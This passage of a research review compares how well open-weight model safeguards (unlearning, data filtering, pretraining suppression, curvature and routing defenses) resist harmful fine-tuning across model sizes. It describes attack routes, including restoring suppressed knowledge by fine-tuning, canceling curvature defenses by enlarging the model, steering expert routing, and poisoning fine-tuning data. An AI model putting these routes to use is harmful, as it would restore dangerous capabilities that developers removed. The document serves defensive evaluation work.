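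The evidence for a size effect comes from three models in one family, all with ordinary safety training but no tamper-resistance defense. The theorem's central ratio includes dataset sizes but not parameter count, so it does not by itself explain the Qwen result. Ji and colleagues leave it to future work to analyze quantitatively whether elasticity increases with parameter count.

### Extra capacity can help either side

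When a defender trains a small model against dangerous knowledge, the model may lose some of it because the same parameters cannot both store the knowledge and learn the behavior that hides it. A larger model may have room for both. Glarou and Jaggi raise this possibility for suppression, their method of training a model against medical text at intervals during pretraining. They suspect that filtering matters more at scale because it removes the text that teaches the knowledge. If they are right, knowledge that is only suppressed should be easier to recover in larger models, and filtering should become more resistant than suppression. Their evidence is indirect. Under attack, a model trained with word-by-word filtering caught up with the suppressed model on medical questions sooner at 1 billion parameters than at 521 million.

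Extra capacity could also make suppression more precise. When a model represents medicine and biology with many of the same internal features, training against one damages the other, which limits how strongly a defender can suppress either without harming general ability. If larger models separate the subjects more clearly, a defender can suppress one more strongly with the same side effects. The effort needed to recover the suppressed knowledge would then increase most for the defenses that side effects had limited on small models, and they would move up the ranking.

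Glarou and Jaggi propose this to explain why suppression can start earlier in pretraining for larger models, since those models may separate the subjects sooner. The side effects at 521 million parameters fit the idea, because starting early damaged biology and general knowledge less than starting late. The resistance results fit less well, because they show no steady trend with size. Starting early gave 83%, 60% and 85% of the resistance of starting late at three increasing model sizes. Nobody has yet examined these models' internal representations to see whether they differ as either explanation requires. Both explanations could also be true of the same model, and clearer separation might help an attacker restore one subject without disturbing the rest.

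### Training against simulated attacks

The most detailed evidence that size can help a defense comes from attacks that change a model's input, not its weights. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) turned language models into classifiers for tasks such as detecting spam, then attacked them by adding text to the input to cause wrong answers. They used Pythia models from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion.

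Size alone did not reliably protect models from attack. On movie reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Adversarial training repeatedly attacks a model and trains it on the results. Larger models needed fewer rounds of this training to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation. The training did not widen any lead in robustness that they started with.

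Howe and colleagues trained the models against text added at the end of the prompt. When they moved the text to a point 90% of the way through the prompt, the larger Pythia models kept most of their protection, while the smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When they moved it to the start, no model size was reliably protected. The differences between sizes were generally smaller in Qwen2.5 than in Pythia, so the effect of size depended on the model family.

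TAR and Booster also train against simulated attacks, but on the weights. If the same pattern holds for weight attacks, both methods would protect larger models against a wider range of attacks, and would improve relative to RMU, which doesn't simulate attacks. It may not hold, because an attacker who fine-tunes the weights can directly undo the defender's training, which an attacker limited to the input can't do. Even input attacks favored the attacker at every model size in the spam test. Each time the defender doubled the computation spent on adversarial training, the attacker could keep the same success rate by less than doubling theirs, though this advantage shrank as the models grew.

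### A limit on slowing fine-tuning

Many defenses try to make harmful fine-tuning slow. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, ask how far this can go. Their starting point is a standard bound on the number of steps that the best possible gradient method needs to be sure of reaching its goal, when the loss is smooth and convex:

steps ≥ √(2*L*‖*θ*₀ − *θ*\*‖² / *ε*) − 1

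The starting weights are *θ*₀, the weights the attacker wants are *θ*\*, *ε* is the error the attacker will accept, and *L* is the greatest curvature of the loss. A defender could increase the distance between *θ*₀ and *θ*\*, but useful fine-tuned weights lie close to the pretrained ones, and methods designed to do this have failed. The remaining option is to increase the curvature. Where the loss curves sharply, an attacker has to take smaller steps to keep training stable.

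Rosati and colleagues built a defense, SpecDef, that raises the curvature by a chosen multiplier and leaves the model's answers essentially unchanged. With a high enough multiplier, ordinary fine-tuning broke down at every learning rate they tried. But they also proved that a knowledgeable attacker can cancel any defense of this kind by making the model larger. The added size grows only with the logarithm of the multiplier, so squaring the multiplier only doubles the added size. On a 360-million-parameter model, canceling multipliers of 100,000, 1 million and 10 million took about four, six and ten times as many parameters.

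Under the theorem, the defense multiplies the memory an attacker needs by the same factor at any model size, so the absolute increase grows with the model. A fourfold increase would raise the memory needed for full fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter model from 128 to 512 gigabytes, which a single large machine can hold. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, the requirement would rise from about 45 to 180 terabytes. Such a defense could therefore stop more attackers on a very large model, though not a state or a large company.

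Defenses of this kind share a limit, which is that an attacker who knows how can cancel them. If one defense leads another by several hundred steps on a small model, that lead shows how the two compare against ordinary fine-tuning, but it could disappear against such an attacker on a model of any size. The theorem concerns only the speed of training, so it does not give an attacker facts that a filtered model never learned. The proof covers simple feed-forward networks and extends to common architectures under further technical conditions.

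### Settings that suit one model and not another

Curvature also explains why attack settings may not work on other models. The highest learning rate at which training stays stable is roughly 1/*L*, and *L* varies between models. A rate that works well on an 8-billion-parameter model may make training unstable on another model, or may be too low for the attack to make much progress.

Rosati and colleagues tested ten earlier defenses at five learning rates, almost all on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They counted the steps until the model answered 60% of the WMDP biology questions correctly. One of the ten, gradient difference, trains a model away from dangerous text while preserving its performance on other text.

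| Steps to 60% accuracy | Lowest rate | Second-lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 93 | 30 | 10 |
| RMU | not reached in 510 | 40 | 23 |
| RepNoise | not reached in 510 | 40 | 33 |
| TAR | not reached in 510 | 126 | 66 |
| Gradient difference | not reached in 510 | 223 | 50 |

A tester who used only the lowest learning rate would conclude that all four defenses had held, and could not rank them by how much training recovery took. At the second-lowest rate, RMU lasted 40 steps and gradient difference ranked above TAR. At the highest rate, gradient difference ranked below TAR, but this reversal may be noise because gradient difference's result at the second-lowest rate varied widely between seeds. Model families also differ in the learning rate they need. The unfiltered model from the *Deep Ignorance* project began to learn only at ten times the lowest rate in the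 table.

Defenders may also have to retune their settings when the model changes. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama, a SpecDef multiplier of 1,000 made training break down on every seed at four of five learning rates. On gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters, it did so at only one of three rates, and Rosati and colleagues needed a multiplier of 10,000. But gpt-oss-20b is also a mixture-of-experts model, and the attack on it used LoRA, so the difference may not be due to size alone. Glarou and Jaggi instead had to reduce suppression strength from 5 to 3 at their largest model size to keep general performance comparable. With RMU, defenders also choose the layer at which to scramble activations, and that choice does not carry over directly to larger models because they usually have more layers.

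Some techniques reduce the need for retuning. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained their models with µP, which rescales a network so that the best learning rate for a narrow version also suits a wider one. They still searched for the best attack learning rate separately on each model.

### Expert routing

In a dense model, training can remove a behavior only by changing parameters that process every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, training can instead send the relevant tokens to different experts and leave the original ones almost unchanged. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *GRIP* that training is biased toward this rerouting because one small matrix controls the choice among all the experts in a layer, and adjusting that matrix reduces the training loss more easily than changing the experts does.

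Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SEUF*, found signs that architecture affects unlearning when they applied four methods, including RMU, to two mixture-of-experts models and two dense ones. Even after tuning, the methods generally removed less of the hazardous knowledge from the mixture-of-experts models and damaged their general ability more. For text on a narrow subject, six to nine of the 64 experts in a layer handled most of the tokens. As unlearning proceeded, the model used those experts less and less, and the unlearning then damaged experts that had never held the knowledge. Freezing the routers did not stop the shift to other experts, because changes in one layer alter what the next layer's router receives. The dense models came from different families than the mixture-of-experts models, so architecture may not account for the whole difference.

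If training only routes inputs away from the experts that hold some knowledge, an attacker may still be able to recover it. In Zhu and colleagues' tests on models with 14.3 and 30 billion parameters, an attacker who controlled the routing recovered up to 11% of the knowledge, and 3% after the researchers had constrained the routers during unlearning. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, similarly found that ordinary safety training improved refusals partly by changing the routing, and that the improvement collapsed when they restored the original routing.

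Fine-tuning can also disturb the routing by accident. Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, tracked how models routed harmful requests during fine-tuning. The routing drifted even when the training data were harmless, and the further it drifted, the more harmful the answers became. Keeping the routing close to its original pattern reduced the share of unsafe answers from OLMoE, a model with 6.9 billion parameters, from 62% to 5%. This result is stronger evidence than the correlation alone that routing drift contributes to unsafe answers, because it shows the effect of limiting the drift.

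If safety in a mixture-of-experts model depends on routing, an attack may need to change only a small part of even a very large model, and the recovery budget could be much lower than the total parameter count suggests. Defenses designed for dense models should then fall in the ranking, and those that keep the routing fixed should rise. These effects should weaken the more widely the safeguard is spread, because the model should then behave more like a dense one. Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, found that refusal was spread unevenly across three models and that routing statistics were a poor guide to where it was located. Siddiky (2026), in *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts*, also found no fixed set of experts in control.

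Kim and colleagues also compared four existing defenses across three mixture-of-experts models, which few studies have done. They fine-tuned the models on a summarization task mixed with harmful examples. The scores are the percentage of responses to harmful requests that were unsafe.

| | OLMoE (6.9 billion) | Qwen1.5-MoE (14.3 billion) | DeepSeek-V2-Lite (15.7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 62 | 49 | 70 |
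| SafeInstr | 46 | 11 | 25 |
| SaLoRA | 24 | 28 | 66 |
| Antidote | 40 | 18 | 70 |
| SafeDelta | 13 | 22 | 47 |

SafeInstr, which adds safe examples to the fine-tuning data, was the worst of the four defenses on OLMoE and the best on Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Kendall's tau between the defense rankings is −0.67 for OLMoE and Qwen1.5-MoE, 0 for OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and 0.33 for Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. On a second task, writing database queries, SafeInstr again led on the two larger models, while the OLMoE scores all fell between 33 and 44. These defenses are for fine-tuning services, not released weights. The reversal occurred among mixture-of-experts models that differ little in size by 2026 standards, so something else about the families must have caused it.

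### Distillation, post-training and reasoning

One such difference is distillation, which trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Meta made the 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models by cutting down an 8-billion-parameter model and then training them partly on the outputs of larger models. Alibaba used distillation in the post-training of Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, but used its full post-training process for the 32-billion-parameter version. Comparing sizes within either family therefore also means comparing training methods.

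Distillation could make a safeguard more durable, because a student model learns from its teacher's outputs and does not inherit the knowledge hidden in the teacher's weights. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Bruce Lee and colleagues applied unlearning to a model, trained a fresh one on its outputs, and found the knowledge harder to restore in the student. A weak post-training defense could therefore move up the ranking if distillation followed it. Ordinary distillation is less likely to have this effect, because the teacher has usually not undergone unlearning and the student may see the dangerous text in its own pretraining. It may still help explain why Google's Gemma 2 family is an exception to the size trend in some fine-tuning studies, since its smaller models were distilled and its largest was not.

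Developers also use different amounts and kinds of safety training, and the evidence on its effect is mixed. Howe and colleagues found that larger Qwen2.5 chat models were consistently better at resisting input attacks, whereas the trend in their classifiers was irregular. They attributed this to the chat models' safety training. Ji and colleagues found that more safety training made safe behavior collapse faster under fine-tuning. A model can therefore rank well against hostile prompts and badly against tampering, as models defended with circuit breakers do.

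Reasoning training teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering. Fine-tuning on short harmful answers could damage this skill. Fewer attacks would then stay within a utility limit, and the model would appear more resistant. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned five larger mixture-of-experts models on 500 harmful examples and measured general knowledge before and after. Accuracy fell from 85.4% to 77.5% for gpt-oss-20b and from 89.6% to 89.1% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, both reasoning models. It fell most, from 78.9% to 66.5%, for Mixtral-8x22B, an older model without reasoning training, so reasoning training alone does not explain the damage. After fine-tuning, gpt-oss-20b and Mixtral-8x22B both gave unsafe answers to about four in five harmful requests. Yet if TamperBench's 10% limit applied to this test, the attack would count as a success on gpt-oss-20b, which lost 9% of its original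 accuracy, but not on Mixtral-8x22B, which lost 16%.

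## Experiments that train the same model at several sizes

Models in a released family often differ in training as well as size, so the cleanest way to isolate the effect of size is to train every model from scratch with the same architecture, data and recipe, varying only size and defense. Two teams have trained models this way and then attacked them. Because pretraining is expensive, both teams kept their models below 2 billion parameters. Models that small have too little knowledge of weapons for a test to measure, so both teams used medicine as a harmless stand-in. The defender tries to produce a model that has little knowledge of medicine but still has knowledge of biology and other subjects, and the attacker tries to put the medical knowledge back.

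### From 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models at six sizes on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and compared four defenses. Document filtering drops every page that a classifier labels as medical. Token filtering works on single words or pieces of words, so it affects only the medical passages of a page about something else. Its two versions, loss masking and removal, both avoid training the model to predict medical tokens, but loss masking leaves those tokens in the text while removal replaces them with a placeholder. The fourth defense, RMU, was the only one applied after pretraining.

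Rathi and Radford attacked each model by fine-tuning it on medical research articles from PubMed. They tracked the model's loss, which falls as its predictions improve, on PubMed text it had not seen. They counted a model as recovered once its loss matched that of an unfiltered model of the same size. For each model, they searched for the learning rate that reached this loss in the fewest steps. The best rate varied about threefold between sizes but did not consistently rise or fall with size.

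Larger models were easier to attack when the compute needed for recovery was measured as a share of pretraining compute, and RMU weakened faster with size than any form of filtering. At 1.8 billion parameters, the largest size, undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, loss masking took 3 times as many, and removal took 13 times as many. The order of RMU and document filtering is the least settled part of this ranking, because the gap between them was changing with size and was still only 1.5-fold in the largest model.

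A test without an attack would have ranked RMU first, because its medical loss started about three times as high as that of the model trained with token removal. But RMU's loss fell steeply within a couple of fine-tuning steps, while the filtered models' loss started lower and fell gradually.

Rathi and Radford also report a 7,000-fold slowdown for token removal at 1.8 billion parameters. This figure compares pretraining compute, not the effort needed to recover the capability. Training on unfiltered text would reach the filtered model's poor medical loss with one seven-thousandth of the compute. For document filtering, the slowdown is about 30-fold. Token removal therefore looks more than 200 times as strong as document filtering before an attack, but is only about nine times as hard to undo.

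### DETER and three other defenses at four sizes

Glarou and Jaggi reused this design, with the same web collection and nearly the same architecture, to test DETER, their method of suppression during pretraining. A classifier first ranks the documents by medical content, and the developer removes the top 20% of the corpus. In a test sample, this cut caught 99% of the medical documents, though more than half of what it removed was not medical. The model is then pretrained on the rest. Every 50 steps, the developer inserts one step of gradient ascent, at five times the current learning rate, on the removed documents that ranked as most medical, which makes the model worse at predicting that text. These extra steps add about 2% to the pretraining compute.

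The experiments compared DETER with document filtering alone, token filtering by removal, and RMU applied to the document-filtered model. The attacker again fine-tuned on PubMed articles until the model's loss matched that of an unfiltered model. The table gives the amount of fine-tuning this took relative to document filtering at the same size, with the number of tokens, in millions, in parentheses.

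| Parameters | 113 million | 224 million | 521 million | 1,030 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.00 (0.13) | 1.00 (0.12) | 1.00 (0.12) | 1.00 (0.10) |
| Token filtering | 1.26 (0.16) | 1.51 (0.18) | 1.50 (0.18) | 2.16 (0.23) |
| RMU | 1.34 (0.17) | 1.43 (0.17) | 1.40 (0.16) | 1.47 (0.15) |
| DETER | 3.05 (0.39) | 4.07 (0.47) | 13.53 (1.58) | 20.36 (2.09) |

The ranking of the four defenses barely changes with model size. Only RMU and token filtering switch order between the smallest and largest models, so five of the six pairs keep their order and Kendall's tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. The ranking is the same at every size from 224 million parameters upward. The switch may be noise, because at 113 million parameters RMU led token filtering by about 0.01 million tokens, less than the 0.04 million used in a single fine-tuning step.

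DETER's lead changes far more. As the model gets larger, DETER goes from lasting 3 times as many steps as document filtering to lasting 20 times as many, and from 2.3 to 9.4 times as many as the runner-up. A developer who tested only the smallest model would have picked the right defense but underestimated its advantage over document filtering by a factor of nearly seven. That error matters if the developer has to weigh the advantage against DETER's side effects. The 20-fold figure is approximate because document filtering lasted only about two and a half steps at that size. The ratio would have been 25 if it had lasted two steps and 17 if it had lasted three.

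These results allow a rough estimate of *b*, the exponent that relates the number of tokens needed for recovery to model size. Comparing the smallest and largest models gives a *b* of about 0.76 for DETER, 0.15 for token filtering, −0.06 for RMU and −0.1 for document filtering. DETER is the leading defense and has the highest exponent, so nothing in this range suggests that another will overtake it. But DETER's results do not follow a straight line on a log-log plot. Model size roughly doubles in each of the three intervals, yet the number of tokens more than tripled between 224 and 521 million parameters and rose by only 21% and 32% in the other two. This makes the exponent unreliable for predicting results for a model a thousand times larger.

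At the largest size, Glarou and Jaggi also weakened DETER's suppression and had token filtering hide 20% of tokens instead of 15%. Stronger suppression usually made recovery harder in their tests, so weakening it probably lowered DETER's result. Hiding more tokens probably raised token filtering's result, and could account for much of the jump from 1.50 to 2.16. The growth in DETER's lead up to 521 million parameters does not depend on either change. It also appeared when they began suppression 60% of the way through pretraining, with ratios of 3.67, 6.78 and 16.01 at the three smaller sizes.

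The same study also tested whether the timing of a defense matters. Glarou and Jaggi ran gradient ascent on the same medical documents after pretraining a 521-million-parameter model, with an added term to protect ordinary abilities. Recovery then took 1.06 times as much effort as with filtering alone, compared with 13.53 times when they spread the ascent through pretraining. They also tried circuit breakers and another unlearning method, SimNPO, after pretraining, and both resisted recovery less than RMU did. These results suggest that the choice among post-training defenses matters much less than whether to intervene before pretraining ends.

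Side effects were less stable across model sizes than resistance was. Glarou and Jaggi measured how much each defense damaged the model's answers to biology questions. Of the subjects the model was meant to keep, biology was the closest to the one the defenses targeted. They used task loss, which is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to the correct answer. The figures are increases in task loss over an unfiltered model.

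| Increase in biology task loss | 113 million | 521 million | 1,030 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Token filtering | 0.80 | 0.72 | 1.01 |
| RMU | 0.96 | 1.01 | 1.13 |
| DETER | 1.01 | 0.70 | 0.59 |

On the smallest model, with 113 million parameters, DETER did the most damage of the four defenses. At 521 million parameters it did slightly less damage than token filtering and much less than RMU, and tau between the damage rankings at those two sizes is only 0.33. A developer who weighed resistance against side effects on the smallest model might have rejected DETER, even though it did well on both at a billion parameters.

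### Tokens, compute and share of pretraining

Whether larger models are harder to attack depends on the unit. The usual estimate of training compute is six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, and each model saw about 20 pretraining tokens per parameter. For DETER, that gives:

| Recovery cost of DETER | 113 million | 224 million | 521 million | 1,030 million | Largest ÷ smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
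| Fine-tuning tokens | 0.39 million | 0.47 million | 1.58 million | 2.09 million | 5.4 |
| Compute (operations) | 2.6 × 10¹⁴ | 6.3 × 10¹⁴ | 4.9 × 10¹⁵ | 1.3 × 10¹⁶ | 49 |
| Share of pretraining tokens | 0.017% | 0.010% | 0.015% | 0.010% | 0.6 |

From the smaller model to the larger, the number of tokens rises about fivefold and the compute about 49-fold, but the share of pretraining falls by two fifths. Over the same increase in size, the tokens needed to undo document filtering fall by about a fifth and the compute rises about sevenfold, but the share falls to less than a tenth of its value for the smaller model.

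Rathi and Radford found that larger models are easier to attack when the compute needed for recovery is measured as a share of pretraining compute. This is the same as the share of pretraining tokens, because fine-tuning and pretraining involve the same number of parameters. Pretraining tokens grew about 30-fold from their smallest model to their largest, so if the share fell tenfold, the attacker would still need about three times as many tokens on the largest model. Their result is therefore compatible with the rising token counts in DETER. In Glarou and Jaggi's data, every defense also had a lower share at the largest size than at the smallest.

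The best unit for measuring an attack depends on what limits the attacker. Tokens matter most to someone who has trouble finding good text on the dangerous subject, and compute matters most to someone who has the text but few GPUs. Developers can use the share of pretraining to see how much of the original effort an attacker would have to repeat, though this share can shrink even while the absolute amount grows. The choice of unit doesn't change the ranking on a given model, but it can change whether an attack budget set on a smaller model is still adequate for a larger one. A budget fixed in tokens and just large enough to undo DETER at 113 million parameters would have covered less than a fifth of the tokens needed at a billion parameters, while a budget fixed as a share of pretraining would have been more than enough.

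### Why RMU ranks below filtering in one study and above it in the other

Rathi and Radford found RMU easier to undo than document filtering, while Glarou and Jaggi found it harder to undo at every size. Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model already trained on filtered documents, so the attacker had to undo the unlearning and also supply whatever the filter had kept out. Rathi and Radford do not state which model they applied RMU to, but they present it as an alternative to filtering, which implies that they used the unfiltered model. In that case, RMU would have been hiding medical knowledge that was still in the weights.

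The two results are compatible because they concern different uses of unlearning. Unlearning was a poor substitute for filtering, but adding it to filtering increased the resources an attacker needed by 34% to 47%. A table that labeled both results "RMU" would show a ranking reversal unrelated to model size.

The studies also differ in how RMU was tuned. Rathi and Radford used the same settings at every model size, while Glarou and Jaggi searched for new settings at each size. The weight Glarou and Jaggi gave to preserving ordinary abilities fell from 125 on the smallest model to 1 on the largest. They point out that the typical size of activations varies between models, so the same setting has a different effect on each. With tuning at each size, RMU kept a steady margin over document filtering. Some of the decline that Rathi and Radford saw may therefore come from settings that suited small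 models better, but the two studies started from different models, so it is impossible to tell how much.

Document filtering also varies between studies. Rathi and Radford's figures imply that, at 1.8 billion parameters, token removal was about nine times as hard to undo as document filtering. Glarou and Jaggi's ratio at 1.03 billion was 2.16. Rathi and Radford set their classifier to balance missed medical documents against wrongly removed ones. Glarou and Jaggi set theirs to miss as few as possible, and calculated that a balanced threshold would have left 15% of the medical documents in their corpus. A document filter that misses more makes token filtering look better by comparison. The studies also used different optimizers, the algorithms that turn gradients into weight changes. The difference in model size may contribute to the gap between the ratios too.

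### Recovered text is not recovered knowledge

In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, fine-tuning defeats document filtering in about three steps, which seems too few for a model to learn medicine. A further test suggests that the models had not learned it. Glarou and Jaggi tested each model on medical questions when its PubMed loss matched the unfiltered model's. The results are for models with 521 million parameters, and task loss was again higher than the unfiltered model's.

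| Medical task loss | Before the attack | When PubMed loss is level |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.37 | 1.54 |
| RMU | 5.35 | 1.63 |
| DETER | 5.33 | 2.32 |
| Token filtering | 2.64 | 2.34 |

The document-filtered model had recovered by the official measure, but it was slightly worse at medical questions than before fine-tuning. This is probably because fine-tuning first teaches the format and vocabulary of research articles. The unfiltered model had not been fine-tuned this way, so a fine-tuned model can match it on PubMed text without matching its medical knowledge. For RMU, the same few steps did remove most of the damage, as expected of a defense that disrupts the model's processing without removing knowledge.

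DETER's 13-fold lead at this size is therefore in how much training an attacker needs to get the model to predict medical text. Glarou and Jaggi also continued the attack on their two largest models to 0.08% of pretraining tokens, which is 8 million tokens for the 521-million-parameter model and 16 million for the 1,030-million-parameter model. By the end, DETER and token filtering were roughly tied as the most resistant defenses on medical questions, and document filtering was still less resistant.

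The damage before an attack also poorly predicted how long recovery would take. RMU and DETER start with almost the same damage in the table, but DETER took ten times as many tokens to undo. Glarou and Jaggi created a more extreme case at 113 million parameters with two versions of DETER. In one, the optimizer kept separate running records of past gradients for pretraining and suppression, while in the other it mixed them. The mixed version started with a PubMed loss 10.99 above the unfiltered model's, and the separate version only 0.47 above, but undoing them took nearly the same amount of training, 1.62 and 1.66 times as much as undoing document filtering.

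### Localizing knowledge so that it can be deleted

Every filter misses some documents, and a filter's place in the ranking may depend on how much a larger model learns from them. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) tested a defense meant to tolerate such mistakes. Selective gradient masking (SGTM) reserves a small part of every layer for the unwanted subject. Text labeled as belonging to that subject updates only the reserved part. Some of the text labeled as harmless trains the model with the reserved part switched off, so that the rest learns to work without it. All other text trains the model normally. Once the reserved part has started to specialize, unlabeled text on the subject also updates mostly that part. After pretraining, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero, which removes much of what the model learned from text the labels missed.

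Shilov and colleagues measured how much knowledge remains after the deletion. They trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish, deliberately left some of the Spanish stories unlabeled, and tried to remove the Spanish. In one case, the remaining weights learned as much from 144 million unlabeled Spanish tokens as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000, a leakage of 0.7%. Leakage fell steadily as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. With filtering, every missed token has its full effect at any model size.

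This trend suggests that localization should improve relative to filtering as models grow. Shilov and colleagues add that in research on data poisoning, the number of bad examples needed to influence a model stayed about constant as models grew, so larger models would need more accurate filters. In Rathi and Radford's pretraining experiments, however, filtering suppressed medical ability more effectively at each larger size. They still warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a great deal from the few examples that filters miss, and they call for tests beyond 7 billion parameters.

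Shilov and colleagues tested resistance to attack on only one model, which had 254 million parameters and was trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. Their leakage experiments involved no attack. Fine-tuning to the unfiltered model's loss on biology articles took 13 million biology tokens for RMU, 85 million for a filter that removed only biology articles, and 92 million for both SGTM and a stricter filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. SGTM was ahead of the strict filter for the first 150 steps and level with it at 350, so their order depends on when the tester stops fine-tuning. RMU again came last when tested as an alternative to filtering.

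### Why attack budgets do not carry over between papers

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained the largest models in this line of work. They have 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological weapons, then tested on questions from WMDP. The filtered models still resisted fine-tuning on biology papers after 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than ten times what the post-training defenses withstood. Those defenses were circuit breakers, alone and combined with LAT, which trains the model against disturbances of its internal activations. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid the post-training defenses but had no effect on the filtered models.

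O'Brien and colleagues trained only one size, so their result cannot show a trend. It is tempting to supply one by lining it up with the smaller models:

| Study | Parameters | Defense | Domain text used in the attack | Share of pretraining tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Filtering, biology only | 85 million tokens | 2.3% | Matched unfiltered loss on Wikipedia biology |
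| Glarou and Jaggi | 1,030 million | Document filtering | 0.10 million tokens | 0.0005% | Matched unfiltered loss on PubMed |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1,030 million | DETER | 2.09 million tokens | 0.010% | Matched unfiltered loss on PubMed |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Document filtering | 305 million tokens | 0.055% | Still resistant on WMDP questions |

The studies used different criteria for a successful attack, so the table should not be read as a scaling trend. Such a trend would mean that document filtering becomes 850 times weaker between 254 million and 1 billion parameters and then at least 3,000 times stronger by 6.9 billion, which is not a plausible effect of size. Matching a model's loss on PubMed takes little more than learning a style of writing, as the medical questions showed. Shilov and colleagues required the attacked model to match one that had trained on the same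 kind of biology articles, and the attacker needed about two thirds as much biology text as the whole training set contained. Answering WMDP questions requires knowing particular facts.

Counting steps is no better, because step sizes differ between papers. One step was about 33,000 tokens for O'Brien and colleagues, 41,000 for Glarou and Jaggi, and 520,000 for Shilov and colleagues, of which half were biology and half were other subjects. A defense that "survives 100 steps" has therefore been tested against 3 to 26 million tokens of relevant text, depending on the paper. The optimizer matters too. When Glarou and Jaggi pretrained and attacked their 113-million-parameter filtered model with AdamW, a standard optimizer, recovery took 0.27 million tokens, twice as many as with the newer Muon.

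The number of tokens in a given share of pretraining depends on the training recipe. Shilov and colleagues used about 15 pretraining tokens per parameter, Glarou and Jaggi used 20, and O'Brien and colleagues used 80. Commercial developers use far more. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter, so 0.010% of its pretraining would be about 1.5 billion tokens. Nobody has shown that the number of tokens needed for recovery rises in proportion to pretraining, and elasticity would predict that some defenses weaken as pretraining increases.

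O'Brien and colleagues argue that attackers are probably limited more by the supply of good text than by compute. Their attack on the 6.9-billion-parameter models took about 17 hours on two GPUs, so running it longer would cost little, whereas building the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000. This is a reason to measure attacks in unique tokens when the safeguard is the model's lack of knowledge. Their attack made two passes over the same documents, so only about half of its 305 million tokens were unique.

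They also found an attack that reverses the ranking of the defenses. When the prompt included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models used it readily, while models with circuit breakers often failed to. Combining this attack with fine-tuning defeated every defense they tried. Filtering's lead in all these experiments applies to attackers who have to teach the model the subject, not to those who can look up the answer and put it in the prompt.

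### From a billion parameters to a trillion

Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 2,700 times as many parameters as the largest model in the DETER experiments, and every model in these studies is dense. Rathi and Radford's controlled comparisons span a 30-fold range of model sizes, and Glarou and Jaggi's span a ninefold range. Extending their trends to the largest open models means extrapolating over a much wider range of sizes than the experiments cover, and to a different architecture.

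Even within that range, Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model only once. They averaged over three fine-tuning runs that differed only in the order of the PubMed articles, so the averages account for random variation in the attack but not in pretraining. DETER's lead is too large for this to matter much to its first place, but new pretraining runs could easily change the order of RMU and token filtering, which are close. The irregular growth of DETER's cost could also partly reflect chance in the pretraining of a single model.

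Medicine is a broad subject that makes up a noticeable part of the web, while the knowledge a developer most wants to keep out of a model is narrow and rare. With a narrow subject, developers have less text for suppression training, and attackers have less to collect. Neither team tested whether the defenses would rank in the same order on a narrow subject.

These experiments also test only protection that comes from missing knowledge. Most open-weight models rely on trained refusal, and filtering pretraining data does not seem to protect behavior in the same way. O'Brien and colleagues attacked another team's models, whose pretraining data had been filtered for toxic and harmful content, and found that these models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They argue that a model needs precise facts to give expert help, but hardly any to be rude or comply with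 a request. Neither set of controlled experiments includes TAR, Booster or SEAM, which appear in the public rankings at 7 to 8 billion parameters. Glarou and Jaggi list a comparison with TAR as future work.

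## Fine-tuning released models of different sizes

The controlled experiments stop below 2 billion parameters. To get results at 30 or 70 billion, researchers have to fine-tune models that companies have released, and these differ in more than size. Most of these comparisons use models with only ordinary safety training, so they measure how easily an attacker defeats safeguards that nobody has reinforced against tampering.

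### Twenty-four models and one attack

Early evidence on size was limited and mixed. In 2023, Alexander Wan and colleagues fine-tuned one model at three sizes on partly corrupted data. The two larger versions were more vulnerable in one experiment, and the largest was less vulnerable in another. In *Scaling Laws for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters from eight series: Google's Gemma (1 and 2), Meta's Llama (2, 3 and 3.1), Alibaba's Qwen (1.5 and 2) and 01.AI's Yi (1.5).

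They studied data poisoning, in which a small part of an otherwise harmless training set is harmful. This can happen by accident, or because someone wants to get harmful examples past the filters of a company that sells fine-tuning. Each training set had 5,000 examples, mostly passages from books. Harmful questions with helpful answers made up 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2% of the set, and a set with none served as a control.

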